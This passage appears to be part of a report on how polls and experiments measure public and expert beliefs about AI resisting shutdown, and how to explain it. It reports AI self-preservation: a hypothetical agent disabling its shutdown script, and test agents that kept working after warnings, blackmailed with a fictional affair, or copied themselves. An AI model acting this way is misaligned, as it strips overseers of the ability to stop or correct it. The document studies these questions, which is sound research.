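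Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity. This is one of the few poll questions that separate AI acting by itself from people misusing it. It shows why the 73% can't be read as a measure of fear of self-preserving AI, since many of those people may have been thinking of terrorists or governments.

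Reporting that only a third of Americans worry about autonomous agents would be just as wrong, because the question asked which danger worried people *more*, and anyone who feared both had to choose. To find out how many people worry about agents at all, a pollster has to ask about each danger separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, does this and reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

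In the same month, the polling firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults for the news outlet Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to 63%, which the article rounds up to about two-thirds. "Moderate" could mean a 5% chance to one respondent and a 40% chance to another. The Bryson Gillette survey avoided this problem by using a scale from 0 to 100, and about two-thirds of its respondents put the chance that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity at 61% or more. However, that question specified AI "developed without proper safeguards", so a respondent who was sure that safeguards would be in place could still have answered 90.

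Small differences of this kind make it risky to infer a trend from separate polls. The Future of Life Institute cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. Quinnipiac's figure from September 2026 was 73%, about twice as high, but its question used the phrase "could potentially threaten human survival." That is much easier to worry about than the end of the human race, because humanity could survive a threat. The pollsters also differed. Concern may well have grown, since the Quinnipiac poll followed a round of public warnings about rogue AI agents, but nobody can tell how much of the gap reflects a change of mind. The only good way to find out is to repeat one question in the same words.

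None of these questions shows what people think an AI system would be doing, or why. They also tie autonomy to harm. The record-sorting agent disables its shutdown script on its own, without directly hurting anyone, and a respondent who believes that agents do this all the time cannot report that belief. A question about control can have the same gap. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults consider it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, but this result doesn't show whether they think AI could escape that control.

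Longer surveys don't necessarily cover beliefs about AI self-preservation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on two national surveys, one from February and March and one from June and July. The questions are about data centres, how much people have heard about AI, how often they use it, and its likely effect on 13 areas of life, from utility bills to children's safety. None are about what AI systems can do or why they would do it.

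### What happens to people with no opinion

Many people have never thought about whether an AI system would resist being switched off, and pollsters differ in what they do with them. In the AIMS supplement, the percentages for agree-or-disagree items count only people who had an opinion. Suppose that 1,000 people respond to the statement "AI systems can act to avoid being switched off", with these invented results:

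| Answer | People | Share of everyone | Share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 330 | 33% | 55% |
| Disagree | 270 | 27% | 45% |
| No opinion | 400 | 40% | Left out |

A headline could truthfully report that a third of people agree, or that a majority of those with an opinion agree. Leaving out "of those with an opinion" would make the second claim false. The percentage of all people who agree is the percentage among those with an opinion multiplied by the share of people who have one, which here is 55% × 0.6 = 33%.

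Leaving unsure people out of the percentages can make a large difference in real surveys too. Annenberg includes them. In February and March 2026, 43% of its respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, and 30% were not sure. Without the unsure respondents, the 43% would be 61%.

Dropping "unsure" answers also changes whose opinions count. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the economy, 28% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, compared with 13% of heavy users. Heavy users were also more optimistic, so dropping the unsure answers would skew the results towards their views. The same thing would probably happen with questions about self-preservation, and would exclude the people who most need an explanation.

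Leaving out people who gave no answer can also change a trend. In a trend table from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in education rose 10 points, from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while the share without an answer fell from 15% to 9%. Among people who gave an answer, the rise was about 7 points. Both figures are valid, but a comparison between surveys has to use the same basis throughout.

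AIMS doesn't calculate all its percentages from the same group of respondents. When Pauketat and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2024, 17% of their main sample believed that sentient robots or AIs already exist, 45% believed that they do not, and 38% were not sure. These percentages include everyone, whereas those for the agree-or-disagree items leave out people without an opinion. Leaving out the "not sure" answers here would raise the 17% to 27%, so the 17% can't be compared directly with the survey's agreement figures.

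Some pollsters don't let respondents say they are unsure. In a May poll by CBS News (2026) with YouGov, the published table for one yes-or-no question on AI shows 71% answering yes and 29% no, with no column for other responses. People who have no view must guess or skip the question, and readers can't tell the guesses from firm beliefs.

"Not sure" may be the best-informed answer to a question about a disputed cause. Experts disagree about whether a general drive to survive explains any of the behaviour seen in tests, and a respondent who knows this has good reason not to answer true or false. The questionnaire should therefore offer both "I haven't thought about it" and "I've thought about it but I'm undecided". A writer would treat these two groups differently, since the undecided respondents may already know the arguments.

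### Who answers the questions

In November and December 2024, the AIMS researchers asked two samples the same questions. They recruited 1,099 adults through Ipsos and other survey panels to match the US census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. They recruited another 1,510 through Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for fewer traits. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports statistically significant differences between the samples on 82% of the items.

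The 82% counts how many items differed, not how far apart the answers were. With samples of this size, a gap of about 4 percentage points is enough for statistical significance when opinion is evenly split. Some of the gaps were much larger than that:

| | Ipsos and other panels | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Had held a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |
| Had none of the listed experiences with AI | 48% | 16% |
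| Believed that sentient AIs already exist | 17% | 11% |
| Supported a ban on developing sentient AI, among those with an opinion | 66% | 57% |

Prolific users had more experience of AI, were more liberal and less religious, and had more education but lower incomes. They also saw AI as less of a threat. Weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily so that the sample resembles the population, is unlikely to correct for all of this. Based on the traits that Pauketat and colleagues measured, the Prolific users should have found AI slightly *more* threatening than the other sample did, but they found it less so. People who join Prolific must therefore differ from everyone else in some way the researchers didn't measure, and weighting can't adjust for an unknown trait.

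The studies by Rethink Priorities, the Existential Risk Observatory, and Moreira and colleagues used Prolific participants, so they could overestimate or underestimate how common beliefs are. Prolific users find AI less threatening, which should make them less likely to list it as a cause of human extinction, but they also encounter it more, which should make it come to mind more easily.

The other sample is the better guide of the two, but it isn't a fully accurate benchmark. Its members had also signed up to answer surveys, and although they match the census on six traits, they may not match the public in their curiosity about technology or distrust of it.

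Published margins of error cover only the chance variation from random sampling, not differences between sources of respondents. Bryson Gillette gives ±2.2 points for its 2,000 respondents, which is the textbook figure for a purely random, unweighted sample. Weighting usually widens the margin. Annenberg accounts for this and reports ±3.5 points for 1,320 people, where the simple formula would give ±2.7. Margins are also wider for subgroups. Only about 300 of Bryson Gillette's respondents (15%) had low scores, so even the simple formula gives ±5.7 points for them. The Prolific and panel samples differed by 9 points on banning sentient AI, and a larger sample from either source would only have made that source's own figure more precise.

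A survey can also check whether people hold the beliefs they report by asking them again. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 of its respondents in both surveys, about four months apart. Their answers on AI's overall effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. That is moderately stable for a subject that had been in the news for years. Answers about why an AI program would block its own shutdown would probably be less stable, because many respondents would be thinking about the question for the first time. If someone says in March that the program wanted to finish its job and in July that it feared death, a researcher shouldn't count either answer as a settled mental model.

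## Comparing lay and expert beliefs one by one

Suppose a survey finds that 30% of people hold a belief about AI shutdown that few experts hold. Some of these people may have a fact wrong, while others may know the facts and care about something that the experts don't. An explanation could help the first group but would probably just annoy the second. Researchers should therefore determine which kind of difference it is before anyone drafts an explanation.

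Five kinds cover most cases. The examples here use the record-sorting agent that finds a script set to switch it off at noon.

| Kind of difference | Example | What a writer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A factor lay people have not heard of | Someone has never considered that the agent needs permission to edit the script | Add the fact |
| A belief the evidence contradicts | Someone thinks a chatbot without tools could delete the script | Correct it, and explain why it seemed plausible |
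| A different emphasis | Someone accepts that the agent might delete the script, but worries more about a dishonest employee misusing it | Give what evidence there is on both dangers |
| A difference of values | Someone accepts the experts' estimate of the risk, but thinks faster work is worth it | Leave the judgement to the reader |
| A point on which experts are split too | Someone expects that a much more capable agent would get round any off switch | Describe the disagreement |

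It makes sense to check first whether experts disagree among themselves, since researchers can't mark a belief wrong if many specialists share it. Differences in emphasis and differences in values are the hardest to tell apart. An interviewer can ask, "Suppose the experts are right about how likely this is. Would you feel differently?" People who say yes were relying on a different estimate, and those who say no probably disagree about what matters.

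### Studies that asked both groups the same questions

In three large studies, experts and the public answered matching questions. The questions did not cover whether an AI system would resist shutdown, but they did cover some of the beliefs that underlie views on it.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having an inner point of view, from which a system might perceive things or feel pleasure or pain. This is somewhat broader than sentience, because a system that saw colours but felt no pleasure or pain would have subjective experience without being sentient.

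The two groups made similar forecasts. The median researcher put the chance that an AI system with subjective experience already existed at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2100, the medians were 70% and 60%. The groups differed more over what a machine could do without subjective experience. For example, 68% of the public thought an AI would need it to match a skilled human therapist, compared with 43% of researchers. For a fair judge, the figures were 61% and 33%.

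One question isolates a difference of values fairly well. Dreksler and colleagues asked people to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, and then to say whether it should have "computing rights", such as maintenance and access to energy. Among the public, 49% agreed, compared with 35% of researchers. Everyone answered under the same assumption, so teaching people more about AI wouldn't obviously close this gap. Someone who thinks a machine has a right to energy might also object to switching it off.

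Both samples have weaknesses. The public sample came from Prolific, whose users see AI as less of a threat than members of other survey panels do. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation said only that the survey was about AI, so researchers with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to respond.

For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Philipp Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,110 members of the German public (1,100 in the paper's main text) and 119 academic experts. Each person rated 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen" within ten years. The results below show these ratings converted to a scale from −100 to +100, and include the scenarios most relevant to AI acting on its own, with misuse for comparison.

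| "In 10 years, AI ..." | Experts' average | Public's average |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can recreate itself | +12 | +21 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |

The public found the alarming scenarios more likely than the experts did, but still rated most of them as unlikely. Loss of control is the only scenario in the table that the public, on average, expected to happen and the experts did not. The experts did expect AI to make independent decisions that affect people's lives, so they apparently think it can do this and still remain under control.

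Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, compared with about 230 members of the public. Brauner and colleagues don't report how much ratings varied for individual scenarios, but the standard deviation across the whole study was about 67 points. With that much variation, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 28 points between the two averages. The first four gaps in the table are larger than that. The gap on misuse is probably real too, because ratings that average 91 on a scale ending at 100 can't vary much. The gaps on AI recreating itself and making independent decisions could be due to chance.

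The study also uses "expert" fairly loosely. Only 57 of the 119 experts described themselves as experts or recognised authorities, while the rest said they were well-informed or had basic knowledge. The team recruited partly through its own academic networks, and 77 of the experts were from Germany.

Brauner and colleagues also compared how experts and the public weigh AI's risks, and their results do not establish that experts care less about them. An expert's overall opinion of AI depended about three times as strongly on its perceived benefits as on its perceived risks, while for the public the ratio was about two to one. But when the team compared scenarios instead of people, risk had almost the same weight in both groups.

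Pew Research Center has the best public sample of the three because it recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. The two groups were about equally worried about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and biased decisions (55% of each). The largest gap among these specific worries was over job losses, which greatly concerned 25% of experts and 56% of the public.

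More than half of each group also wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, which has little to do with whether an operator can stop an agent.

Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI's next 20 years* came nearer to self-preservation by asking about AI "thinking on its own". Experts and the public were far apart on how likely this was. But the phrase could mean having experiences, choosing goals or working without a prompt, so even a large gap is little evidence of what either group expects an AI to do when it is being shut down.

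The public's mood has barely changed since then. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 9% of US adults were more excited than concerned and 52% were more concerned than excited. The expert figures are two years old, and rapid progress in AI since may well have changed experts' minds.

### What an average can hide

Suppose that researchers ask four invented groups of 100 people how likely an AI agent is to resist shutdown.

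| Invented group | Answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| United experts | All say 10% | 10% |
| Public with a worried minority | 80 say 10%, 20 say 90% | 26% |
| Divided experts | 50 say 5%, 50 say 95% | 50% |
| Unsure public | All say 50% | 50% |

The averages of the first two groups differ by 16 points because 20 of the 100 members of the public gave answers 80 points higher than the experts' (20% of 80 is 16). The other 80 gave exactly the experts' answer. An explanation should be aimed at the 20 people who differ. A survey that reported only averages would not show this split, and a headline might report that the public thinks resistance is more than twice as likely as experts do.

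No expert gave an answer near 50%, although the last two groups appear to agree because they have the same average. Telling the public that "experts think it's about fifty-fifty" would therefore be false.

Dreksler and colleagues asked the public and researchers when an AI system would be more likely than not to have desires and preferences and act on them. The two groups' answers overlapped a lot, although 27% of the public and only 6% of researchers answered "never". The two sets of results would have matched if about 21 in every 100 members of the public had answered differently.

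In their forecasts about AI subjective experience for 2100, researchers disagreed with one another far more than the typical researcher disagreed with the typical member of the public. The two groups' medians were only 10 percentage points apart, but the middle half of the researchers' answers ranged from 30% to 95%, and the middle half of the public's ranged from 24% to 95%.

The experts' average of −24 for loss of control in the German study is hard to interpret without the spread of their answers. Nearly all of them could have chosen the mildly doubtful option, which counts as −20. Or 62% could have been certain that it won't happen and 38% certain that it will. Only the first result would justify calling the public's view unusual.

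An expert average also depends on who responds. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the respondents were men. If half had been women and each group's percentage had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been about 50%.

### Six beliefs about self-preservation

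The comparison below uses the answer key of 5 December 2026 for what AI systems can do. No published survey appears to have measured any of the first five beliefs directly, so most of the lay evidence comes from related questions.

| Belief | Lay evidence | Expert position | Kind of difference | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI must be conscious to resist shutdown | Not measured; 45% of the public in Dreksler and colleagues say that *agency* requires subjective experience | Resistance doesn't require consciousness | Evidence contradicts it | High that it is wrong; low on how common it is |
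| A programmed machine cannot have goals | Not measured; 27% in the same survey say AI will never have desires and act on them | Engineers don't write a model's behaviour line by line; experts disagree about goals of its own | Evidence contradicts the premise; experts are split on the conclusion | High on the premise; low on the conclusion |
| Someone can always switch it off | Not measured; the public in Brauner and colleagues leans towards expecting loss of control | Divided, with safety researchers the most doubtful | Experts are split | High on the split; low on lay views |
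| AI wants to live as animals do | Not measured; 6% in Dreksler and colleagues thought AI could probably already feel pleasure or pain | Most doubt that current systems feel anything; a general survival drive is disputed | Experts are split, though the comparison with animals is weak | Moderate on today's systems; low on future ones |
| AI can already copy itself freely | Not measured | Some models can do it on request, in tests with easy targets | Evidence contradicts "freely"; people may not know what copying requires | High for now, but could soon be out of date |
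| The danger is people misusing AI, not AI acting alone | 52% of US adults in Quinnipiac's poll worried more about people, 33% about agents | Many experts also put misuse first, but few would rule out the other danger | Different emphasis | Moderate |

The belief that an AI must be conscious to preserve itself is the clearest error. Tests show that AI agents sometimes resist shutdown. Someone could reply that those agents must have been conscious, but few people in either group would say so, since both groups thought current systems were unlikely to have any experiences. A simpler counterexample is a watchdog, an ordinary program that restarts another program whenever it stops. We can explain the restarts without supposing that the watchdog is conscious.

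It is less clear how many people make this error. When Dreksler and colleagues asked what agency requires, 45% of the public chose subjective experience and 43% chose emotions, compared with 27% and 23% of researchers. But only 20% of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to accumulate vast wealth. Gathering resources is one of the drives that Omohundro expected in a goal-directed system. Most lay people seem able to imagine a machine doing this without feelings, though they may be reluctant to call it "agency".

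People who say that a programmed machine cannot have goals may mean several things by "goal". In May 2024, 59% of the public thought AI was probably already intelligent, which Dreksler and colleagues defined as being able to achieve goals in many environments, compared with 40% of researchers. The public was more sceptical when asked about AI having desires and acting on them. Many people therefore seem to accept that a machine can pursue a target but doubt that it can want anything. This distinction is reasonable, and in Field's survey, experts were divided on whether future AI systems will have goals of their own. However, the evidence contradicts the idea that a language model does only what engineers wrote into it.

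The belief that people can always switch an AI off is hard to classify. An operator can cut the power to the record-sorting agent's server, but "always" also covers far more capable systems, about which experts disagree, so a researcher should not record the belief as an error. It may not be the typical lay view either. The German public was less confident than the experts that AI would stay under human control, and the comments that Rethink Priorities collected about switching AI off came only from people who had rejected a warning about extinction. A campaign to convince the public that off switches can fail might tell many people what they already suspect.

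There is better evidence about where people could have got the idea that AI wants to live than about how many people believe it. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people's written answers about AI mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *2001*, a spaceship's computer tries to kill the astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Someone who mentions the film may be thinking of that scene or just of computers that go wrong, and an interviewer would have to ask them to find out.

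Comparing AI with animals suggests a cause that language models lack. Animals avoid death largely because their ancestors survived long enough to reproduce, whereas developers adjust a language model to predict text and produce answers that score well. The test results also fit poorly with a simple animal instinct, because clear instructions often remove the resistance. Some resistance does depend on what will happen to the agent itself, however, so experts can still reasonably dispute whether there is a drive of some other kind. They are also divided about the future, with 67% of the AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey thinking that AI systems able to suffer could one day exist.

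For self-copying, the only comparable ratings are for the German scenario in which AI "can recreate itself". The public and experts gave it similar ratings, and although experts rated it slightly riskier (60 against 52), the gap is small enough to be chance. However, the question was about the next ten years rather than the present, and "recreate" could also mean designing a successor. People who think AI already copies itself freely may not know that a working copy needs the model's weights and a machine that can run them. It is also wrong to think that AI can't copy itself at all, since some models have done so in tests. A questionnaire should therefore ask both whether AI can copy itself and whether it already does so freely.

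Many experts also see misuse as the main danger. The German academics rated "Is misused by criminals" the most likely of all 71 scenarios, 115 points above loss of control. The public rated it only 50 points above loss of control. The focus on misuse is therefore no more a sign of ignorance in the public than in these experts. Treating the two dangers as alternatives is a mistake, because agents in tests have resisted shutdown without any malicious user, and a criminal could tell an agent to copy itself and then lose control of the copy.

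### Whether the method treats the public as ignorant

Sorting beliefs in this way can look condescending, as if experts had the right answers and the public only had to catch up. Social scientists use the term "knowledge deficit model" for the related idea that people distrust a technology because they know too little about it. Knowledge evidently doesn't shift opinions of AI in one consistent direction. Brauner and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, but they also cite studies in which familiarity with AI was associated with more trust.

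The method's developers answer the objection partly through their procedure. Researchers add factors that the experts missed, as in the Kenyan food safety study, and explain only what is relevant to people's decisions. This is a good answer where the experts have left something out, but it is less convincing where the two groups disagree, because researchers still draw the expert diagram first and judge the interviews against it.

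For AI, it is also hard to decide who counts as an expert. Many philosophers define consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience, yet only 53% of AI researchers said that consciousness requires it, about the same as the public's 51%. Dreksler and colleagues suggest that their brief definitions may not have conveyed the idea. Even so, people who are skilled at building AI systems are not necessarily experts on minds, and a diagram that includes sentience should draw on people who study it.

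AI researchers aren't especially good at guessing what the public believes. Dreksler and colleagues asked them how likely the typical member of the public would think it is that AI will have subjective experience by 2034. The researchers' median guess was 50%, but the public's actual median was 30%. They may have thought the public more credulous than it was, though they also guessed 50% for other AI researchers, whose actual median was 25%. This is a good reason to interview lay people instead of asking experts what lay people believe.

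Lay people also raise concerns that experts pass over. In a written answer to Pew, a schoolteacher worried that AI was taking over children's curiosity and problem-solving, and that they would never learn to think through something difficult. Wiblin said he would not put such worries at the top of his list, and thought few people in the AI industry would. AI had made him feel more capable at work, but the concern made more sense to him when he imagined his own child growing up without ever having to do a task unaided.

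The teacher's concern, though not about shutdown, suggests one way people could become too dependent on a system to switch it off, as the invented interviewee expected a hospital would. If people no longer know how to do a job without AI, they may leave it running even when they have good reason to stop it.

Yam also pointed out that people chose to go online or buy a smartphone, but they often can't tell when they are dealing with AI. Experts who discuss off switches usually imagine an operator who knows which system is running and where. A patient or job applicant may not know there is anything to switch off, so an expert panel should consider whether that changes who could notice a problem and ask for the system to be stopped.

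## Testing what explanations and warnings change

An explanation of shutdown resistance can cover only a few points, so a writer should choose those that could affect readers' decisions. For example, someone setting permissions for an AI agent needs to know that the agent can only disable a script it can access, whereas a theorem about optimal policies won't help them.

According to *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, the usual aim of risk communication is to bring people's understanding closer to that of experts. This aim is suited to correcting the belief that an AI must be conscious to resist shutdown, but much less suited to explaining why agents resist, because experts don't agree on the reason.

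The draft then needs to be tested because, as Kara Morgan and Fischhoff point out, nobody can know how well a message works without finding out how people interpret it. The test should include a control group that reads something else, since answering questions about AI and shutdown might itself change people's opinions. It should also measure understanding and alarm separately, because a reader could learn a lot from an explanation and still worry about a chatbot that has no means of blocking its shutdown.

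A message that increases worry is not necessarily flawed, since some readers will be learning about a real behaviour for the first time. *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* recommends testing whether a message improves comprehension and helps people achieve the outcomes they prefer. A message can meet that standard even if a reader understands it and still disagrees with the writer about what to do.

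### Two sample explanations

No published experiment appears to have tested an explanation of shutdown resistance on its own. The two drafts below are invented, and both describe the same test results. The "survival draft" explains them with a wish:

Researchers gave AI agents a job, then warned them that they would soon be shut down or replaced. Some agents resisted by continuing to work after the warning or threatening to reveal a fictional manager's affair. Agents complied more often when their instructions were clear. An agent can prevent its shutdown or replacement only if it has access to the controls, so the choice of what it can access matters. So far, the evidence comes from tests, not everyday use.

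The "causes draft" describes the behaviour and what might produce it:

So far, the evidence that some AI agents act to prevent their shutdown or replacement comes from tests, not everyday use. In these tests, agents kept working after a warning or threatened to reveal a fictional manager's affair, and some behaved differently when their own future was at stake. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because shutdown gets in the way of a task, the agent's instructions conflict, or the agent is imitating stories about machines. An agent can do all this without feeling anything. Clear instructions often stop the behavior, but not always. An agent can block a shutdown only if it can reach the controls, so it matters what the agent has access to.

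The survival draft states a general drive to survive as a fact, but the answer key marks that claim as disputed. This problem is clear without a reader test. A writer might defend "wants" as a figure of speech that helps people predict what an agent will do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts that attributing intentions to animals helps people predict their behaviour, but adds that this doesn't establish that the animals have intentions. Biologists have explained goal-directed behaviour in bacteria without mentioning intentions. The causes draft tries to do the same for AI agents, which makes it longer and less memorable.

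### What readers infer about feelings and independence

The survival draft never mentions feelings, but readers may assume the AI has them. The best evidence comes from *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026), which tested what people infer about an AI when they read that it is autonomous or sentient.

The researchers began with three pilot studies of 374 people in total. In one, people defined "autonomy" and "sentience" in their own words. They connected autonomy with independence, freedom and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. In another, people ranked the capacities that belong to each, and "free will" came up for both. The last tested the descriptions for the main experiments.

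In those experiments, 2,702 US adults read about an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion "can turn themselves on at any time". When a cool breeze enters the room, Corion turns itself on, stops doing maths and reads about wind and heat instead. In the version without autonomy, it stays off until somebody turns it on. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze, while the non-sentient one feels nothing. All participants also read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

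Experiment 1 (254 people) varied only autonomy, and Experiment 2 (256 people) varied only sentience. The table gives the results as Cohen's $d$, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\text{mean of one group}-\text{mean of the other}}{\text{standard deviation}}.$$

A $d$ of 0.3 is small. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the higher-scoring group would score higher about 58% of the time.

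| Outcome | Effect of describing Corion as autonomous | Effect of describing Corion as sentient |
|---|---|---|
| Corion seems autonomous | 3.20 | 1.64 |
| Corion seems sentient | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion seems to have a mind | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| AI deserves good treatment | 0.44 | 0.24 (could be chance) |
| Fairness applies to AI | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| AI is harmful to people | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12 (could be chance) | 0.30 |

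Readers who learned only that Corion was autonomous rated it about 30 points more sentient, on a scale from 0 to 100, than readers of the non-autonomous version did. The reverse inference was stronger, as readers rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous than the non-sentient one.

Experiments 3 (741 people) and 4 (1,451 people) told every reader about both traits, covering all four combinations. With both traits stated, readers inferred much less about one from the other. Calculated from the statistics that Pauketat and colleagues report, the effect of sentience on perceived autonomy was about 0.4 instead of 1.64, and the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience was about 0.25 instead of 1.30. These experiments used different samples at different times from the earlier ones, but the most likely reason for the drop is that people guess at a trait when nobody has told them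 about it. A writer who says that an agent acted on its own should therefore also say that it need not feel anything, as the causes draft does.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy makes AI seem more threatening than sentience does. They base this on the later experiments, in which autonomy still had a detectable effect on perceived harm but sentience no longer did. In the table, the two effects on perceived harm are about the same size. One possible explanation is that the sentient Corion in Experiment 2 alarmed people because they assumed it was also autonomous, and that its sentience no longer bothered them once they read that it wasn't.

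The effect of autonomy was small throughout. It was 0.28 in Experiment 1 (about half a point on a seven-point scale) and works out to roughly 0.24 in Experiment 3 and 0.11 in Experiment 4. The harm questions asked about robots and AIs in general, so they don't show how dangerous people thought Corion was.

Autonomy had no detectable effect on support for bans in any of the three experiments that varied it. Sentience raised support in Experiment 2, lowered it in Experiment 3 and made no difference in Experiment 4. The questions concerned developments such as AI-enhanced humans, so participants had no way to express support for a compulsory off switch.

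Corion is also a poor match for an agent that resists shutdown. It turns itself on and picks its own goals, while the record-sorting agent gets its goal from the company and stops somebody from turning it off. People might find the record-sorting agent more alarming than an assistant that reads about the weather, or less alarming because the agent is doing its job.

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) used real AI systems instead of an imaginary one, and their materials are closer to the two drafts. They randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, by explaining how they generate text, as tools, or as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought language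 models had each of 40 mental capacities.

Only the companion video changed these ratings much. The average rating for the set of capacities that includes feelings, intentions and free will was 2.15 after the companion video and 1.62 in the other groups. The overall increase remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers had drawn further conclusions for themselves. A second study of 604 people, nine months later, found the same pattern.

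The machine video did not lower ratings compared with no video. Ratings of feelings and intentions had little room to fall, because most people already put them near the bottom of the scale. Still, the result suggests that a mechanical explanation won't lead people to give up what they already believe about an AI's mind. A "wants to survive" explanation seems more likely to add a belief than a mechanical one is to remove it.

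### Whether human-sounding words matter

The companion video differed from the others in content as well as vocabulary. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) isolated vocabulary by keeping the facts the same and changing only the phrasing. They tested 815 US adults who had no background in computer science.

Each person read a seven- or eight-page briefing packet of excerpts from three published articles. Some packets were about language models and others about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Hou and colleagues wrote each packet in two versions, one that described AI in human-sounding terms and one that described it plainly. For example, they wrote in the human-sounding version that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the plain version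 that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They also changed descriptions of an AI crafting content to descriptions of people using AI to produce it.

A fifth packet, called "Doomsday", contained warnings. It combined an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. The researchers included it to check that one reading session could change anyone's mind.

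People rated their agreement with three statements about human control before reading the packet, and with three different statements on the same topic afterwards. The first three were that AI can influence opinions, that people may rely on it too much, and that it may become harder to override. The later three were that AI systems may act in ways nobody fully understands, that people may be unable to control the harm they do, and that "humans may no longer be able to turn them off". The table gives average agreement.

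| Packet | Readers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-sounding | 175 | 3.17 | 2.88 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | 3.23 | 2.81 |
| Recommendation systems, human-sounding | 191 | 3.19 | 2.44 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | 3.18 | 2.49 |
| Warnings | 97 | 3.21 | 3.07 |

Agreement fell in every group, including the one that read the warnings. This doesn't show that the warnings reassured anyone, because it is easier to agree that AI can influence opinions than that people won't be able to turn it off. The useful comparison is between groups that read different packets.

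The choice of words made little difference on that comparison. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For the packets on both technologies together, the results were about seven times as likely if wording had no effect on views about control as if it had an effect of the size the researchers thought plausible. For language models alone, the ratio was only about two, which they count as inconclusive. People who read the human-sounding version about language models were more concerned by about a tenth of a point.

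The subject of the packet seems to have mattered more. People who read about language models ended up nearly 0.4 points more concerned about control than people who read about recommendation systems. One reason may be that the language-model packets said outright that nobody fully understands these systems, which was also the topic of one of the three later statements.

The study by Hou and colleagues is good evidence that a few human verbs in a neutral article won't cause alarm, but it is weak evidence that "wants to survive" is harmless when a wish to live is the article's whole explanation. Hou and colleagues didn't ask whether AI has feelings or wishes, which are the beliefs that "wants" seems most likely to affect. They did ask who was responsible when AI caused harm, and found that wording had little effect on the answers. Their human-sounding packets also described models as thinking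 and deciding, but not as fearing death.

The causes draft would not count as plain by Hou and colleagues' standard either, because it describes agents as acting, threatening and imitating. Removing all of that language would make the draft misleading. Hou and colleagues usually fix such wording by describing the AI as something people use, but nobody was using the agent to prevent its own shutdown.

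### What a warning adds

The warnings packet clearly changed some opinions. After reading it, people saw AI's effect on society as more negative than they had when asked the same question beforehand. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, while readers of every other packet became more confident.

Hou and colleagues call the result on human control inconclusive, but they compared agreement before and after reading, using different statements each time. The table allows a better comparison, between the groups after reading. The warnings group was about 0.6 points more concerned about control than people who had read about recommendation systems, and about 0.2 points more than people who had read about language models. Hou and colleagues report no test of these gaps, and the warnings group was small, but the warnings probably did make people more worried about losing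 control. It is impossible to tell how much of that came from the blackmail tests and how much from Hinton or the overview.

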